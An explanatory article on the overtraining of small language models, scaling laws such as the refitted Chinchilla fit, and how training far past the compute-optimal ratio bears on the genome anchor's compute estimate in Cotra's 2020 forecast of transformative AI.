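# Overtraining small language models and what it does to the genome anchor's compute estimate

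## What overtraining means and what the genome anchor assumed

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its developer must decide how large to make it and how much text to train it on. With a fixed amount of computing, a larger model has to be trained on less text. Overtraining means training a model on far more text than is efficient for its size. The practice has spread among small models since 2024. Several developers have trained models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 10 to 36 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, which is roughly a hundred to a few thousand times the efficient amount.

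These small models are about the size of the one assumed by the genome anchor, a hypothesis in Cotra's (2020) *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train a "transformative" AI model, one that could change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The genome anchor assumes that this model has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, some 750 million, and she calculates the computing from that number.

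### Parameters, tokens and training compute

The number of parameters, P, is the model's size. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one, on average about three quarters of an English word. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm then adjusts each parameter slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss measures how bad the predictions were, so lower is better. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, and researchers average it over a lot of text. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 13.5%.

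Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the usual approximation. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so this forward pass costs 2 operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter contributed to the error, costs about twice as much again, or 4. Together they make 6 operations per parameter per token, and for D tokens of training text:

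C ≈ 6 × P × D

The formula leaves out some small terms, such as the lookup tables that turn tokens into numbers. It applies to dense models, which use every parameter on every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so it needs less compute than the formula gives for its full size.

Model size and training data count equally in the formula. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, the same as training a model with 10 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, but the two models will not predict text equally well.

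### The scaling law and the 20-to-1 rule

Researchers have to find by experiment which split of a compute budget between model size and training data gives the lowest loss. Kaplan and colleagues gave the first influential answer in 2020. Their fits implied that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more data. Large models of the next two years followed that advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, fewer than two per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and the same number of tokens, about one per parameter.

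Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned this view. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to Kaplan's team using one training length and one learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking the adjustments as training goes on) for every model, which made shorter training look worse than it is. They then tested their conclusion at scale with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla took about the same compute to train as Gopher, but it correctly answered 67.6% of the questions in a broad set of exam-style tests, against Gopher's 60.0%.

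The same work put the loss into a formula, known as a scaling law. With P for the parameter count (the scaling-law papers write N), it reads:

L = E + A/P^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would incur, because text is not fully predictable. A/P^α is the extra loss from finite model size, which remains however long a model with P parameters trains. B/D^β is the extra loss from finite training, which shrinks as the number of training tokens, D, grows. The constants A, B, α and β come from fitting the formula to measured losses.

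The fit published in 2022 had a flaw. It implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the two other methods in the same paper, and Chinchilla itself, pointed to about 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a study from the research organisation Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the original results from a published plot, reading each loss off the colour of its dot, and fitted the formula again. The 2022 fitting program had stopped too early, as its authors later confirmed. The new fit was:

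L = 1.8172 + 482.01/P^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The standard errors on A and B are large (about 125 and 1,293), and those on the exponents small, about 0.02 each.

The rule of thumb follows from this formula in a few steps. Hold compute fixed, so that D = C/(6P). Making the model 1% larger then cuts the size penalty by about α percent, but it also leaves 1% fewer tokens, which raises the data penalty by about β percent. The loss is lowest where the gain and the cost cancel:

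α × A/P^α = β × B/D^β

Solving for D with the 2024 coefficients gives about 17 billion tokens for a model of 750 million parameters, or 23 tokens per parameter. The ratio is about 20 at 8 billion parameters and about 18 at 70 billion. It changes so little over a hundredfold range of sizes that one number can serve as a rule. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) repeats the derivation and attributes this to the exponents α and β, which are nearly equal, so the best ratio barely depends on the compute budget. A model trained near this ratio is compute-optimal. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a compute-optimal model with 1 billion parameters needs 20.2 billion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

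### Overtraining and overfitting

Overtraining is training well beyond that point, and it is naturally measured by tokens per parameter, D divided by P. No sharp boundary separates a compute-optimal model from an overtrained one. A model trained on 40 tokens per parameter is only slightly past the optimum, but recent small models are trained on thousands or tens of thousands.

Suppose a developer keeps the size at 750 million parameters and goes on adding text. The compute formula and the 2024 coefficients together give these values:

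| Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 billion | 20 | 6.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2.61 |
| 150 billion | 200 | 6.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.38 |
| 1.5 trillion | 2,000 | 6.8 × 10²¹ | 2.29 |
| 15 trillion | 20,000 | 6.8 × 10²² | 2.24 |

The loss keeps falling, but each tenfold increase in text lowers it by less than the one before, and no amount of text takes it below 2.21, the sum of the size penalty and E. By the same formula, a model of about 4 billion parameters trained on about 87 billion tokens would reach the last row's loss of 2.24 with roughly a thirtieth of the compute. Developers accept the extra training compute mainly because a small model is cheaper to run once it is in use. Besiroglu and colleagues cite this trade-off as a reason for wanting a formula that is accurate away from the optimum.

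The lower rows are less reliable than the upper ones because the runs behind the coefficients stopped at about 500 billion tokens, so the figures for 1.5 and 15 trillion are extrapolations. The form of the law may also be wrong, since it adds the two penalties together and so makes the benefit of extra data the same at every size. *Skaling* (2026) couples size and data instead, and on one full set of training runs its errors were less than half those of Hoffmann's form for sizes or token counts outside the fitted range.

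Overfitting is a different problem from overtraining. A model overfits when it predicts its training texts much better than new ones, so its loss on the training text keeps falling while its loss on new text stalls or rises. The risk is greatest when a model is large relative to its data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the penalty depends on the ratio P^0.74/D, which falls as the number of tokens (D) increases at a fixed model size (P). By that measure, an overtrained small model is far from overfitting if its training text is fresh. Hoffmann and colleagues trained on fewer tokens than their dataset contained, so their training loss was a fair estimate of the loss on new text. They left the case of several passes over the same text to later work. A developer who runs out of new text and repeats the old text many times could in principle overtrain and overfit at once.

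### The genome anchor

Cotra's forecast of when transformative AI might arrive treats compute as the main bottleneck. It asks how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and when a developer could afford that much. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute, which affects the second question. For the first, she based six hypotheses on biology, since the human brain is the one existing proof that general intelligence is possible. One starts from the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32, and another from the computation of all animal brains since the first neurons. Three more assume ordinary neural networks scaled up to the brain's processing power, which leads to models of around 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The genome anchor assumes the same processing power but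 a model some 400,000 times smaller. Cotra gave it 10% of the weight in her combined estimate, according to Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the framework.

The smaller size rests on the idea that evolution searched among genomes, which are compact instructions for growing brains, rather than directly among all possible large brains, and that human researchers might manage something similar. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and four of them fit in a byte, so Cotra centred the parameter count on 7.5 × 10⁸ and allowed three orders of magnitude either way. An empirical scaling law then gives the number of training data points as a constant multiplied by a power of the parameter count. Multiplying the data points by the compute that each one requires gives the total, with a median of about 3 × 10³³ FLOP. A data point here is the stretch of experience a model must process before anyone can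 tell whether a small change to it was an improvement, which is much larger than a token. For the genome anchor, Cotra set it at 1 to 32 years of experience at human speed.

Once the size is set, then, the amount of data is set too, apart from uncertainty about the constant and the power. That was a reasonable way to describe large language models in 2020, when developers chose size first and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens. Like the 20-to-1 rule, it assigns one quantity of data to each size. Developers of small models no longer follow any such rule. Two models of about 750 million parameters can differ a thousandfold in training tokens, and therefore in compute, which casts doubt on an estimate that derives compute from the parameter count. Cotra foresaw a version of this problem. One of her doubts about the genome anchor was that researchers might have to train such a compact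 model much closer to convergence, the point at which more training no longer helps, and that its data needs would then grow faster with size than those of ordinary models.

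## The 2020 estimate for a genome-sized model

To turn a parameter count into training compute, Cotra used a formula with more terms than C ≈ 6 × P × D:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute a model uses per subjective second, the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in one data point. F × H is therefore the compute needed for one data point, and K × P^α is the scaling law for the number of data points.

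Cotra assigned probability distributions to the terms and combined them into a distribution for training compute. The genome anchor's median is 3 × 10³³ FLOP, so if the hypothesis is right and developers use 2020 methods, she thinks the true figure is equally likely to be above or below that number. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which she considered optimistic for 2020, a run of that size would have cost 30 quadrillion dollars, several hundred times the world's yearly economic output.

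### Compute per subjective second: F

The subjective second allows a comparison between a model and a brain that run at different speeds. In an example from Cotra that Epoch AI quotes, a person reads three or four words per second. A model that reads 3,000 to 4,000 words per second, and performs 1,000 times as many operations per second as a brain, uses the same compute per subjective second as the brain. Cotra converts GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens into about 100 billion subjective seconds, or roughly three tokens per subjective second.

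Her central estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She set F ten times higher, at 10¹⁶, to allow for 2020 network designs being less efficient than the brain. She compares a brain's compute per second to the energy a device uses while it runs. A brief investigation by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised her on the project, found that human-made devices were roughly 10 to 1,000 times worse than their natural counterparts in energy use, so her factor of ten is at the optimistic end of his range.

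In the genome anchor, F does not depend on P, which is the oddest feature of the hypothesis. In an ordinary network, F rises with P. Each parameter takes part in roughly 1 to 100 operations per output, and Cotra supposed that a model working at human speed would produce between 0.1 and 10 outputs per second. From these ranges she settled on about 30 operations per parameter per subjective second, which implies a network of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. For the genome anchor she kept the 10¹⁶ but cut the parameters to 7.5 × 10⁸, so each parameter has to take part in about 13 million operations per subjective second.

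A dense language model with 750 million parameters performs two operations per parameter per token when it runs. At three tokens per subjective second, that is about 4.5 × 10⁹ FLOP per subjective second, some two million times less than the value of F in Cotra's estimate. The genome-sized model in that estimate therefore has as few parameters as a small language model but takes as much compute to run as a brain.

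### The length of one data point: H

Cotra thinks the horizon is close to one token for a model that only has to write plausible English, because the next token shows almost at once whether a change to the model helped. She sets it at years in the genome anchor because of the ability she thinks a transformative model would need.

Cotra argues that to transform the economy by itself, a model would have to learn new jobs or fields of research about as efficiently as a person does. The standard training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), is far less efficient. DeepMind's AlphaStar trained on the equivalent of 400,000 years of the strategy game StarCraft, whereas human professionals need a few years of play. SGD has improved little in this respect over decades of use, and Cotra doubts that researchers will write by hand a learning algorithm that matches the human one. She expects them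 to use SGD to find a model that has its own, better way of learning, an approach known as meta-learning. Natural selection did something similar with animals, and a difference in learning ability took about a generation, meaning months or years, to affect how many offspring an animal left. A developer might have to watch two nearly identical models for a comparable time to tell which learns new skills better.

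For the genome anchor, she made H log-uniform between 3 × 10⁷ and 10⁹ subjective seconds, or about 1 to 32 years. Log-uniform means that H is equally likely to fall within any doubling in the range. The upper end is longer than it took a person in the ancestral environment to grow up and have children. The median is 1.7 × 10⁸ seconds, about five and a half years, which she rounds to five.

The hypotheses that scale up ordinary networks come in short-, medium- and long-horizon versions, but the genome anchor has only a long-horizon version. Epoch AI explains that, as in evolution, feedback on how well a particular genome does is sparse and slow, so a search over genome-like models makes sense only with long horizons. Shortening the horizon length H would lower the estimate in direct proportion, and Cotra called the horizon length of the ordinary networks her biggest source of uncertainty.

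### The number of data points: K × P^α

The genome's size enters the formula only through this last part. Cotra considered the byte count fairly certain and "information in the genome" a much clearer idea than the FLOP per second of a brain. The number of parameters a programmer would need to match the genome is less certain. She noted that a more careful estimate would have to consider how human designs compare with the genome and what fraction of the genome concerns the relevant features of the brain, but she did not attempt one. She centred her estimate of the parameter count on the byte count and took its width, three orders of magnitude either way, from her estimate of a transformative model's size relative to the brain.

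That range runs from 750 thousand to 750 billion parameters. Its effect on compute depends on α, the exponent for how fast data requirements grow with model size. Her working value is about 0.8, so a model ten times larger needs 6.3 times as many data points. If only a tenth of the genome mattered, the estimate would fall by the same factor. Three orders of magnitude change the estimate by a factor of about 250 in each direction, giving a range of roughly 10³¹ to 8 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

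Uncertainty about α matters less here than in her other hypotheses because she estimated the law from existing networks, and 750 million parameters was an ordinary size for a network in 2020. If the law is exactly right at 1 billion parameters, raising α from 0.8 to 1 would multiply the data needs of a network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters by about 12 but change those of a genome-sized model by only 6%.

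### Reproducing the median

The published values are enough to check most of the calculation. One data point requires F × H = 10¹⁶ × 1.7 × 10⁸, or 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing the median of 3 × 10³³ FLOP by that gives about 1.7 billion data points, or 2.3 per parameter. This is equivalent to some 10 billion subjective years of experience, compared with about 3,000 years of reading for GPT-3's training text.

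It is harder to tell whether the scaling law also gives 1.7 billion data points. In the part of her report that presents the genome anchor, Cotra states values for K and α only once, in a worked example about a model that learns new video games, where K is 1,700 and α is 0.8. (The printed calculation raises 10¹¹ to the power 0.8, but her total of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP follows only if the model has the 3 billion parameters she had just assumed.) For 750 million parameters, these values give 2.1 × 10¹⁰ data points and about 4 × 10³⁴ FLOP, twelve times her median.

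| Rule for the amount of data | Data points | Per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One data point per parameter | 7.5 × 10⁸ | 1 | 1.3 × 10³³ |
| Implied by Cotra's median | 1.7 × 10⁹ | 2.3 | 3 × 10³³ |
| The 20-to-1 rule of 2022 | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ | 20 | 2.6 × 10³⁴ |
| K = 1,700 and α = 0.8 | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ | 28 | 3.7 × 10³⁴ |

Every row uses the same F and the middle value of H. In a rough calculation about mice, Cotra used the shortcut of assuming one data point per parameter. Here, that assumption gives an estimate close to the median of about 10³³ FLOP that Epoch AI gives for the genome anchor.

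Rounding probably accounts for the difference between Cotra's figure and Epoch AI's. The three ordinary-network hypotheses differ only in H, by a factor of a thousand from one to the next, so their medians should also be about a thousand apart. Cotra gives 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁸ FLOP, and Epoch AI gives 10³², 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁷. Both sets fit if the true medians are near 3 × 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 3 × 10³⁷ and each of the outer two was rounded up in one document and down in the other. Such rounding changes a median by a factor of three, which leaves most of the factor of twelve unexplained.

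A smaller exponent does not explain the rest of the gap either. The genome anchor and the long-horizon network hypothesis use the same F and scaling law, so after correcting for their different H, the ratio of their medians depends only on α and the ratio of their parameter counts. Solving for α gives 0.94 with Cotra's medians and 0.85 with Epoch AI's. Both are above 0.8, and a higher exponent would widen the gap if K stayed at 1,700.

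The remaining factor is K, which would have to be about 140, with α at 0.8, to produce the median of 3 × 10³³. The K in Cotra's full model may typically be well below the 1,700 of her example. Or some of her distributions may be lopsided, in which case the median of the product need not equal the product of the medians. She derived the distributions of K and α in Part 2 of the report and coded them in a Python notebook. Part 3, where the genome anchor appears, doesn't include them, and its numbers are not enough to decide between the two explanations. She later removed probability from levels of compute that companies could already afford, but this took away less than 5% of the genome anchor's distribution, which is too little to matter.

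The discrepancy is small compared with the factor of 250 that Cotra's uncertainty about P allows in each direction. But her own numbers could justify anything from 1 to 28 data points per parameter, so the 2020 estimate only loosely determines the amount of data. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the 2020 post that released the work, she described the quantitative estimates as "very much in flux" and said many of the inputs were not well pinned down.

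The 20-to-1 rule saves compute for a developer who is free to choose a smaller model, but it raises the estimate from Cotra's formula almost ninefold, because the genome fixes the model's size and only the amount of data can change. Any finding that models of a given size benefit from more data raises the genome anchor's estimate in the same way, unless the compute needed per data point also falls.

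### A genome-like architecture

The formula estimates the compute needed to train a model with 750 million parameters and brain-scale compute, but it doesn't explain how anyone could build one. Cotra distinguishes two readings of the hypothesis. On the literal reading, researchers who set out in 2020 could have designed, within two to five years, an architecture that has about 750 million parameters and is capable of transformative work. The precedent is evolution, which produced the brain from a genome that does not list the strength of each of the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections. The genome-like model would similarly use a small set of learned numbers to generate a very large computation.

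Cotra was quite sceptical of this. Her first reason is the 13 million operations per parameter. She calls an ordinary neural network a very agnostic architecture, meaning that its designers need to know little about how a brain works because training supplies almost everything. With a million times fewer parameters and the same amount of computation, the designers have to supply much more of the structure themselves, which is a long step back toward conventional programming. Such programs are possible. She mentions Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, whose designers had to know a great deal about chess. It tuned a number of parameters in its evaluation of positions by analysing thousands of master games and did the rest by programmed search.

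She also argued that if models with few parameters and a lot of computation could get impressive results in language or games from a modest number of data points per parameter, somebody would already have been using them, because they would have saved a lot of training compute. Since nobody was, she concluded that researchers would first have to work out how the genome codes for a brain and imitate it, or invent something equally good without that knowledge. Overtrained small language models do not answer this objection, because they have seen an enormous amount of data per parameter and perform only the usual couple of operations per parameter per token.

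The last doubt is whether SGD could find the right 750 million numbers, even if somebody found a way to turn them into a brain-scale program. There was very little evidence that it could. Small changes to compact instructions might have large and erratic effects, so that training takes an indirect path to a good setting, or the method might not work with gradients at all. Either problem would increase the amount of data needed, and she also worried that the model might need to train closer to convergence, which would increase it too. In her formula, ten times as many data points per parameter means ten times the training compute. Experiments with overtrained models bear most directly on her doubt about convergence, because they measure what a network of fixed size gains from data far beyond the usual amount.

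### A bound on long-horizon data

Cotra found the other reading more compelling. In that reading, developers train an ordinary network with perhaps 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters rather than a genome-sized one, and the genome only indicates how much of the training must be long-horizon experience.

A large network learns many things at once, over different timescales. Grammar can be judged within a few words, while skill at mastering a new profession might take years. Natural selection worked slowly, over generations, and any information it accumulated about building a good learner had to fit into the genome, which is small compared with the brain. So perhaps there is relatively little to learn over horizons of years, and a network can learn everything else from short-horizon data such as text. If the data needed scales with the amount to be learned, about 750 million parameters' worth of long-horizon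 learning requires the same 1.7 billion long data points as before.

Suppose the network needs one data point per parameter, 3 × 10¹⁴ in all, and 1.7 billion of them last about five and a half years each while the rest last half a minute. The long ones are only about six in every million, but they take about 97% of the compute. The total is still close to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. The formula gives the same answer for two quite different projects because each subjective second takes 10¹⁶ FLOP on either reading and the short data points add so little.

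She remained somewhat sceptical even of this version. The main evidence against both it and the architectural reading was the weak state of meta-learning in 2020. Mice have genomes of about the same size as ours, so on the genome anchor, long-horizon training of a model with 750 million parameters should be enough to produce a mouse-like learner. She estimated that training such a model to pick up new video games would have cost a little over two million dollars, but researchers had tried for results of this kind without success. Her other hypotheses can explain the failure, since they imply that the models were too small and the horizons too short. The argument depends on what models could do in July 2020 and on her estimate of what a mouse-like learner would cost.

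Cotra also did not see the genome as an especially good guide to the mix of horizons. She considered several others, including one in which a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest-horizon skills, the same share of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on. A share of 80% gives an average horizon of 15 minutes, and a share of 20% gives 4.4 years. The framework does not determine the right share, while the genome at least supplies a number that does not come from the forecaster's judgement.

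For these reasons she gave the genome anchor a weight of 10%, compared with 30% for the medium-horizon network hypothesis, which she thought most likely, and 5% for the anchor based on a human lifetime. Most of the 10% seems to rest on the data-bound reading, because when she assigned the weights she repeated that researchers were unlikely to find a genome-like architecture quickly. This limits what we can learn about the estimate from small language models. A model of 750 million parameters trained on trillions of tokens has the size that the architectural reading requires, but only a tiny fraction of the compute per subjective second. On the data-bound reading, 750 million is not the size of any model, and a small network's performance with extra text is weak evidence of how many years-long data points a very large one would need.

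## The experiment that trained 47 models on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter

Developers overtrain small models mainly to save money on running them. They pay for training once but pay for computation every time someone uses the model, so heavy use favours a smaller model trained for longer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the practice as deliberate and gives Llama 3 8B, trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, as an example. Sampling many answers to each question takes even more computation, which *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) treats as a further reason to overtrain.

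In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) calculated how far a developer should overtrain a model, then trained 47 models to test whether loss keeps falling that far past the efficient point. One of their model sizes was 749 million parameters, almost exactly the size of the genome anchor.

### Paying for training and paying for use

Running a model takes only the forward pass, which uses 2 operations per parameter per token, while training uses 6. Serving three tokens therefore takes as much compute as training on one. If a model trained on 1 trillion tokens serves 3 billion tokens a day, serving will have used more compute than training in less than three years. Sardana and colleagues write that demand for popular models can exceed billions of tokens per day.

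Hoffmann and colleagues had fixed the training compute and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana and colleagues fixed the loss and looked for the lowest total compute. With U for the number of tokens the model will process in use over its lifetime, they minimised

6 × P × D + 2 × P × U

over all combinations of P and D that reach the chosen loss.

In the paper's main example, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects 2 trillion tokens of inference. According to the scaling law, a 7-billion-parameter model reaches the same loss if trained on about 1.24 trillion tokens.

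| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute in use (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | 577 billion | 4.5 × 10²² | 5.2 × 10²² | 9.7 × 10²² |
| 7 billion | 1.24 trillion | 5.2 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²² | 8.0 × 10²² |

The smaller model takes more compute to train but only slightly more than half as much to run, so the developer uses 17% less compute in total. The saving grows with demand. At 10 trillion tokens of use, a developer can match the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model with 28% less total compute by training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text.

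The general rule follows from comparing small changes. Making the model 1% larger raises both the training compute and the compute in use by 1%, while adding 1% more text raises only the training compute. At the cheapest combination, both changes must reduce the loss by the same amount per extra operation, which gives

α × A/P^α = β × B/D^β × (1 + U/(3D))

When U is zero, this is the condition for a compute-optimal model. As U grows, the developer should choose a smaller model, accepting a larger size penalty in return for a smaller data penalty.

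These savings were calculated with the flawed coefficients that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. Besiroglu and colleagues pointed this out about an early version of the work, which had no training runs of its own. The 2024 version added the 47 runs but still used the old coefficients to calculate the savings. The conclusion still holds with the refitted coefficients, under which a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model needs only about 260 billion tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model matches it with about 580 billion, and the saving at 2 trillion tokens of use rises from 17% to 28%.

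The advantage of small models is larger in dollars than in operations, because generating text one token at a time leaves most of the hardware idle. Sardana and colleagues assumed that processors reach 1% of their peak speed when generating text and 50% in training. For a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model and 2 trillion tokens of use, total compute is 1.3% above the minimum, but the cost in dollars is 36% above it.

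The method requires a developer to know the lifetime demand before training starts, which Bian, Yan and Venkataraman consider impractical in *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025). They observe that developers usually choose a size that fits the memory of the device the model will run on. Size is also an imperfect guide to speed. A model computes its layers one after another, so a deep, narrow model runs slower than a shallow, wide one of the same size, and they found differences of up to 3.5 times. These objections concern how developers choose a size. Once a device has fixed the size, a developer with compute to spare can still lower the loss by training on more text, whatever the demand turns out to be.

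### The 47 runs

Sardana and colleagues trained models of six sizes on web text and code, without repeating any of it. They lacked the resources to do the longest runs at every size.

| Parameters | Runs | Most tokens per parameter | Tokens in the longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 151 million | 12 | 10,000 | 1.5 trillion |
| 367 million | 10 | 1,000 | 367 billion |
| 749 million | 9 | 500 | 375 billion |
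| 1.26 billion | 8 | 250 | 315 billion |
| 2.46 billion | 7 | 500 | 1.2 trillion |
| 6.05 billion | 1 | 20 | 121 billion |

The models' loss kept falling up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, although each further reduction took far more text than the one before. Their average score on tests of knowledge, common sense, reading, language and problem-solving also rose with more training. A given drop in loss raised the score more when the loss was already low, so small differences in loss between long runs may matter more than they seem to.

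Only one run, of the smallest model, reached 10,000 tokens per parameter. Only one other run, also at that size, went beyond 1,000. Because of computing problems, the longest run used a batch (the amount of text processed between adjustments) six times larger than the other runs in its group did. Training of the genome-sized model stopped at 500 tokens per parameter, about a hundredth of what some small models now receive.

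Sardana and colleagues then tested how well the scaling law predicts such long runs. They first fitted it to the runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, the range that Hoffmann and colleagues had mostly studied. As they added longer runs to the fit, the curve flattened and the floor E, the loss that no amount of text or parameters can remove, rose from 0.17 to 1.45. They concluded that a law fitted only at ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overestimates the gain from extra data.

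The coefficients published by Sardana and colleagues show how large the error can be for a model with 750 million parameters. At 15 billion tokens, the fit to the short runs and the fit to all runs both predict a loss of about 2.8. At 36 trillion tokens, the top of the range for recent small models, the short-run fit predicts a loss about 0.8 lower, while the fit to all runs predicts one about 0.4 lower. Even the fit to all runs did not match the long runs of the smallest model, and the researchers suspect that the formula is not flexible enough to describe both very small and larger models.

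### Whether small models saturate

These results also bear on an earlier warning from Harm de Vries. In his 2023 blog post *Go smol or go home*, he calculated how much extra compute it takes to reach a given loss with a model smaller than the compute-optimal one. A model at 75% of the compute-optimal size needs 2.8% more compute, one at 50% needs 20% more, one at 30% needs about 100% more, and one at 25% needs 188% more. De Vries called 30% the critical model size and thought it nearly impossible in practice to go lower and still reach the same loss.

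Sardana and colleagues took this as a prediction that models saturate, meaning that more tokens eventually bring no improvement, and they found no such point. De Vries had been more cautious, describing the critical size as a region of diminishing returns and warning that nobody had fitted the scaling law to small models with long training. His claim was about whether a small model can catch up with a larger one, and a small model's loss can keep falling forever without reaching the larger model's.

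The scaling law limits how small a model can be, because training on more text does not reduce the loss penalty for small size. With the refitted coefficients, a model below about 15% of the compute-optimal size cannot match the larger model, no matter how much text it trains on. With Hoffmann's coefficients, which de Vries used, the limit is about 10%. Training in the region de Vries considered also needs more compute under the refit, with about 160% extra at 30% of the compute-optimal size. The 47 runs are good evidence against an early plateau in loss, at least up to 1,000 tokens per parameter, but they do not remove this limit.

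### Predicting long runs from short ones

Overtrained runs are expensive, so researchers would like to predict their loss from cheap ones. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, with 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They rewrote the scaling law in terms of training compute C and tokens per parameter M. If the exponents α and β are equal, substituting P = √(C/6M) and D = √(CM/6) gives

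L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^−η) × C^−η

where η is half of α, and a and b are constants. The bracket contains all the effect of overtraining. For any fixed M, the loss above E falls as the same power of compute, so the lines for different values of M should run parallel on a logarithmic plot. They found this in their data, and Sardana and colleagues saw nearly parallel lines up to 500 tokens per parameter.

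Gadre and colleagues fitted this law to five small runs. Four had 20 tokens per parameter, and the fifth, a model with 11 million parameters, had 320. From these, they predicted to within 0.7% the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, which took 300 times as much compute. Test scores were harder to predict. Their forecast of that model's average error rate on 17 tests was off by 3.6%, and their predictions for individual tests were much less reliable. They also left open whether the benefit of overtraining lasts through the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

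Sardana and colleagues found that short runs are misleading, while Gadre and colleagues successfully predicted a long run from small ones. The two results are compatible because Gadre's fit included one heavily overtrained model, and its target had 640 tokens per parameter, far below 10,000. Bian and colleagues likewise found that a few overtrained runs made their law much more accurate, though they went no further than 160 tokens per parameter.

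The parallel lines are less encouraging for the genome anchor than they may look, because the ratio of tokens to parameters is constant along each line, so the model grows with compute. The architectural reading of the anchor fixes the model's size, and a model of fixed size gains less from each doubling of its training text.

### Tests of the scaling law in 2025

For *Sub-Scaling Laws* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues later trained over 400 models of 20 million to 7 billion parameters on up to 1,700 tokens per parameter. Like Sardana and colleagues, they found that long runs had a higher loss than a law fitted to shorter runs predicted. At 500 billion training tokens, the standard law's predictions were off by 2.5% on average. A version in which both penalties grow with the amount of overtraining was off by 0.16%, although it has more adjustable terms.

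Chen and colleagues traced part of the slowdown to redundant text. They measured redundancy by how tightly a dataset's documents cluster together, and found that models of 100 million and 800 million parameters improved more slowly on the more redundant data. A developer who needs tens of trillions of tokens may have to accept many near-duplicates, and the model would then improve less than a law fitted to varied text predicts.

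*Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies, with about 1,000 models of 0.2 to 6.4 billion parameters. Its smallest models reached about 1,800 tokens per parameter, and a model with 798 million parameters trained on up to 512 billion tokens. Li and colleagues found that, contrary to Hoffmann's formula, the gain from extra text varies with model size. In their law, both the size of the data penalty and the speed at which it shrinks depend on P. On six test runs outside the fitted range, including one with 25 billion parameters, their law was off by 0.5% on average and Hoffmann's form by 2.7%.

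Li and colleagues also report that Hoffmann's form predicts too high a loss at large token counts, so it understates the gain from extra text. This seems to contradict the other experiments, but a formula that is too rigid can err in either direction, depending on the runs it is fitted to. Li and colleagues fitted it to their whole grid at once and examined where it missed, while Sardana and colleagues fitted it to short runs and extrapolated to longer ones.

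The form of the scaling law also affects the estimate of what perfect training could achieve. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted both forms to 117 training runs on program code. Li and colleagues' form fitted slightly better, with an average error of 0.82% against 1.03% for Hoffmann's. It implies that a large enough model with enough data could bring the loss to zero, whereas Hoffmann's form implies a minimum of about 0.22. For a model of 750 million parameters, however, both forms imply a minimum near 0.24, because the model's size sets the limit.

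### The loss curve of a genome-sized model

The table below uses the refitted law from Besiroglu and colleagues to estimate how much extra compute it takes to overtrain a model of 750 million parameters. Each row compares the overtrained model with the compute-optimal model that would reach the same loss.

| Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss | Compute-optimal model with the same loss | Extra compute for the small model |
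|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 billion | 20 | 2.607 | 0.7 billion parameters, 16 billion tokens | almost none |
| 375 billion | 500 | 2.334 | 2.4 billion parameters, 51 billion tokens | 2.3 times |
| 1.5 trillion | 2,000 | 2.285 | 3.1 billion parameters, 67 billion tokens | 5.3 times |
| 36 trillion | 48,000 | 2.235 | 4.4 billion parameters, 92 billion tokens | 67 times |

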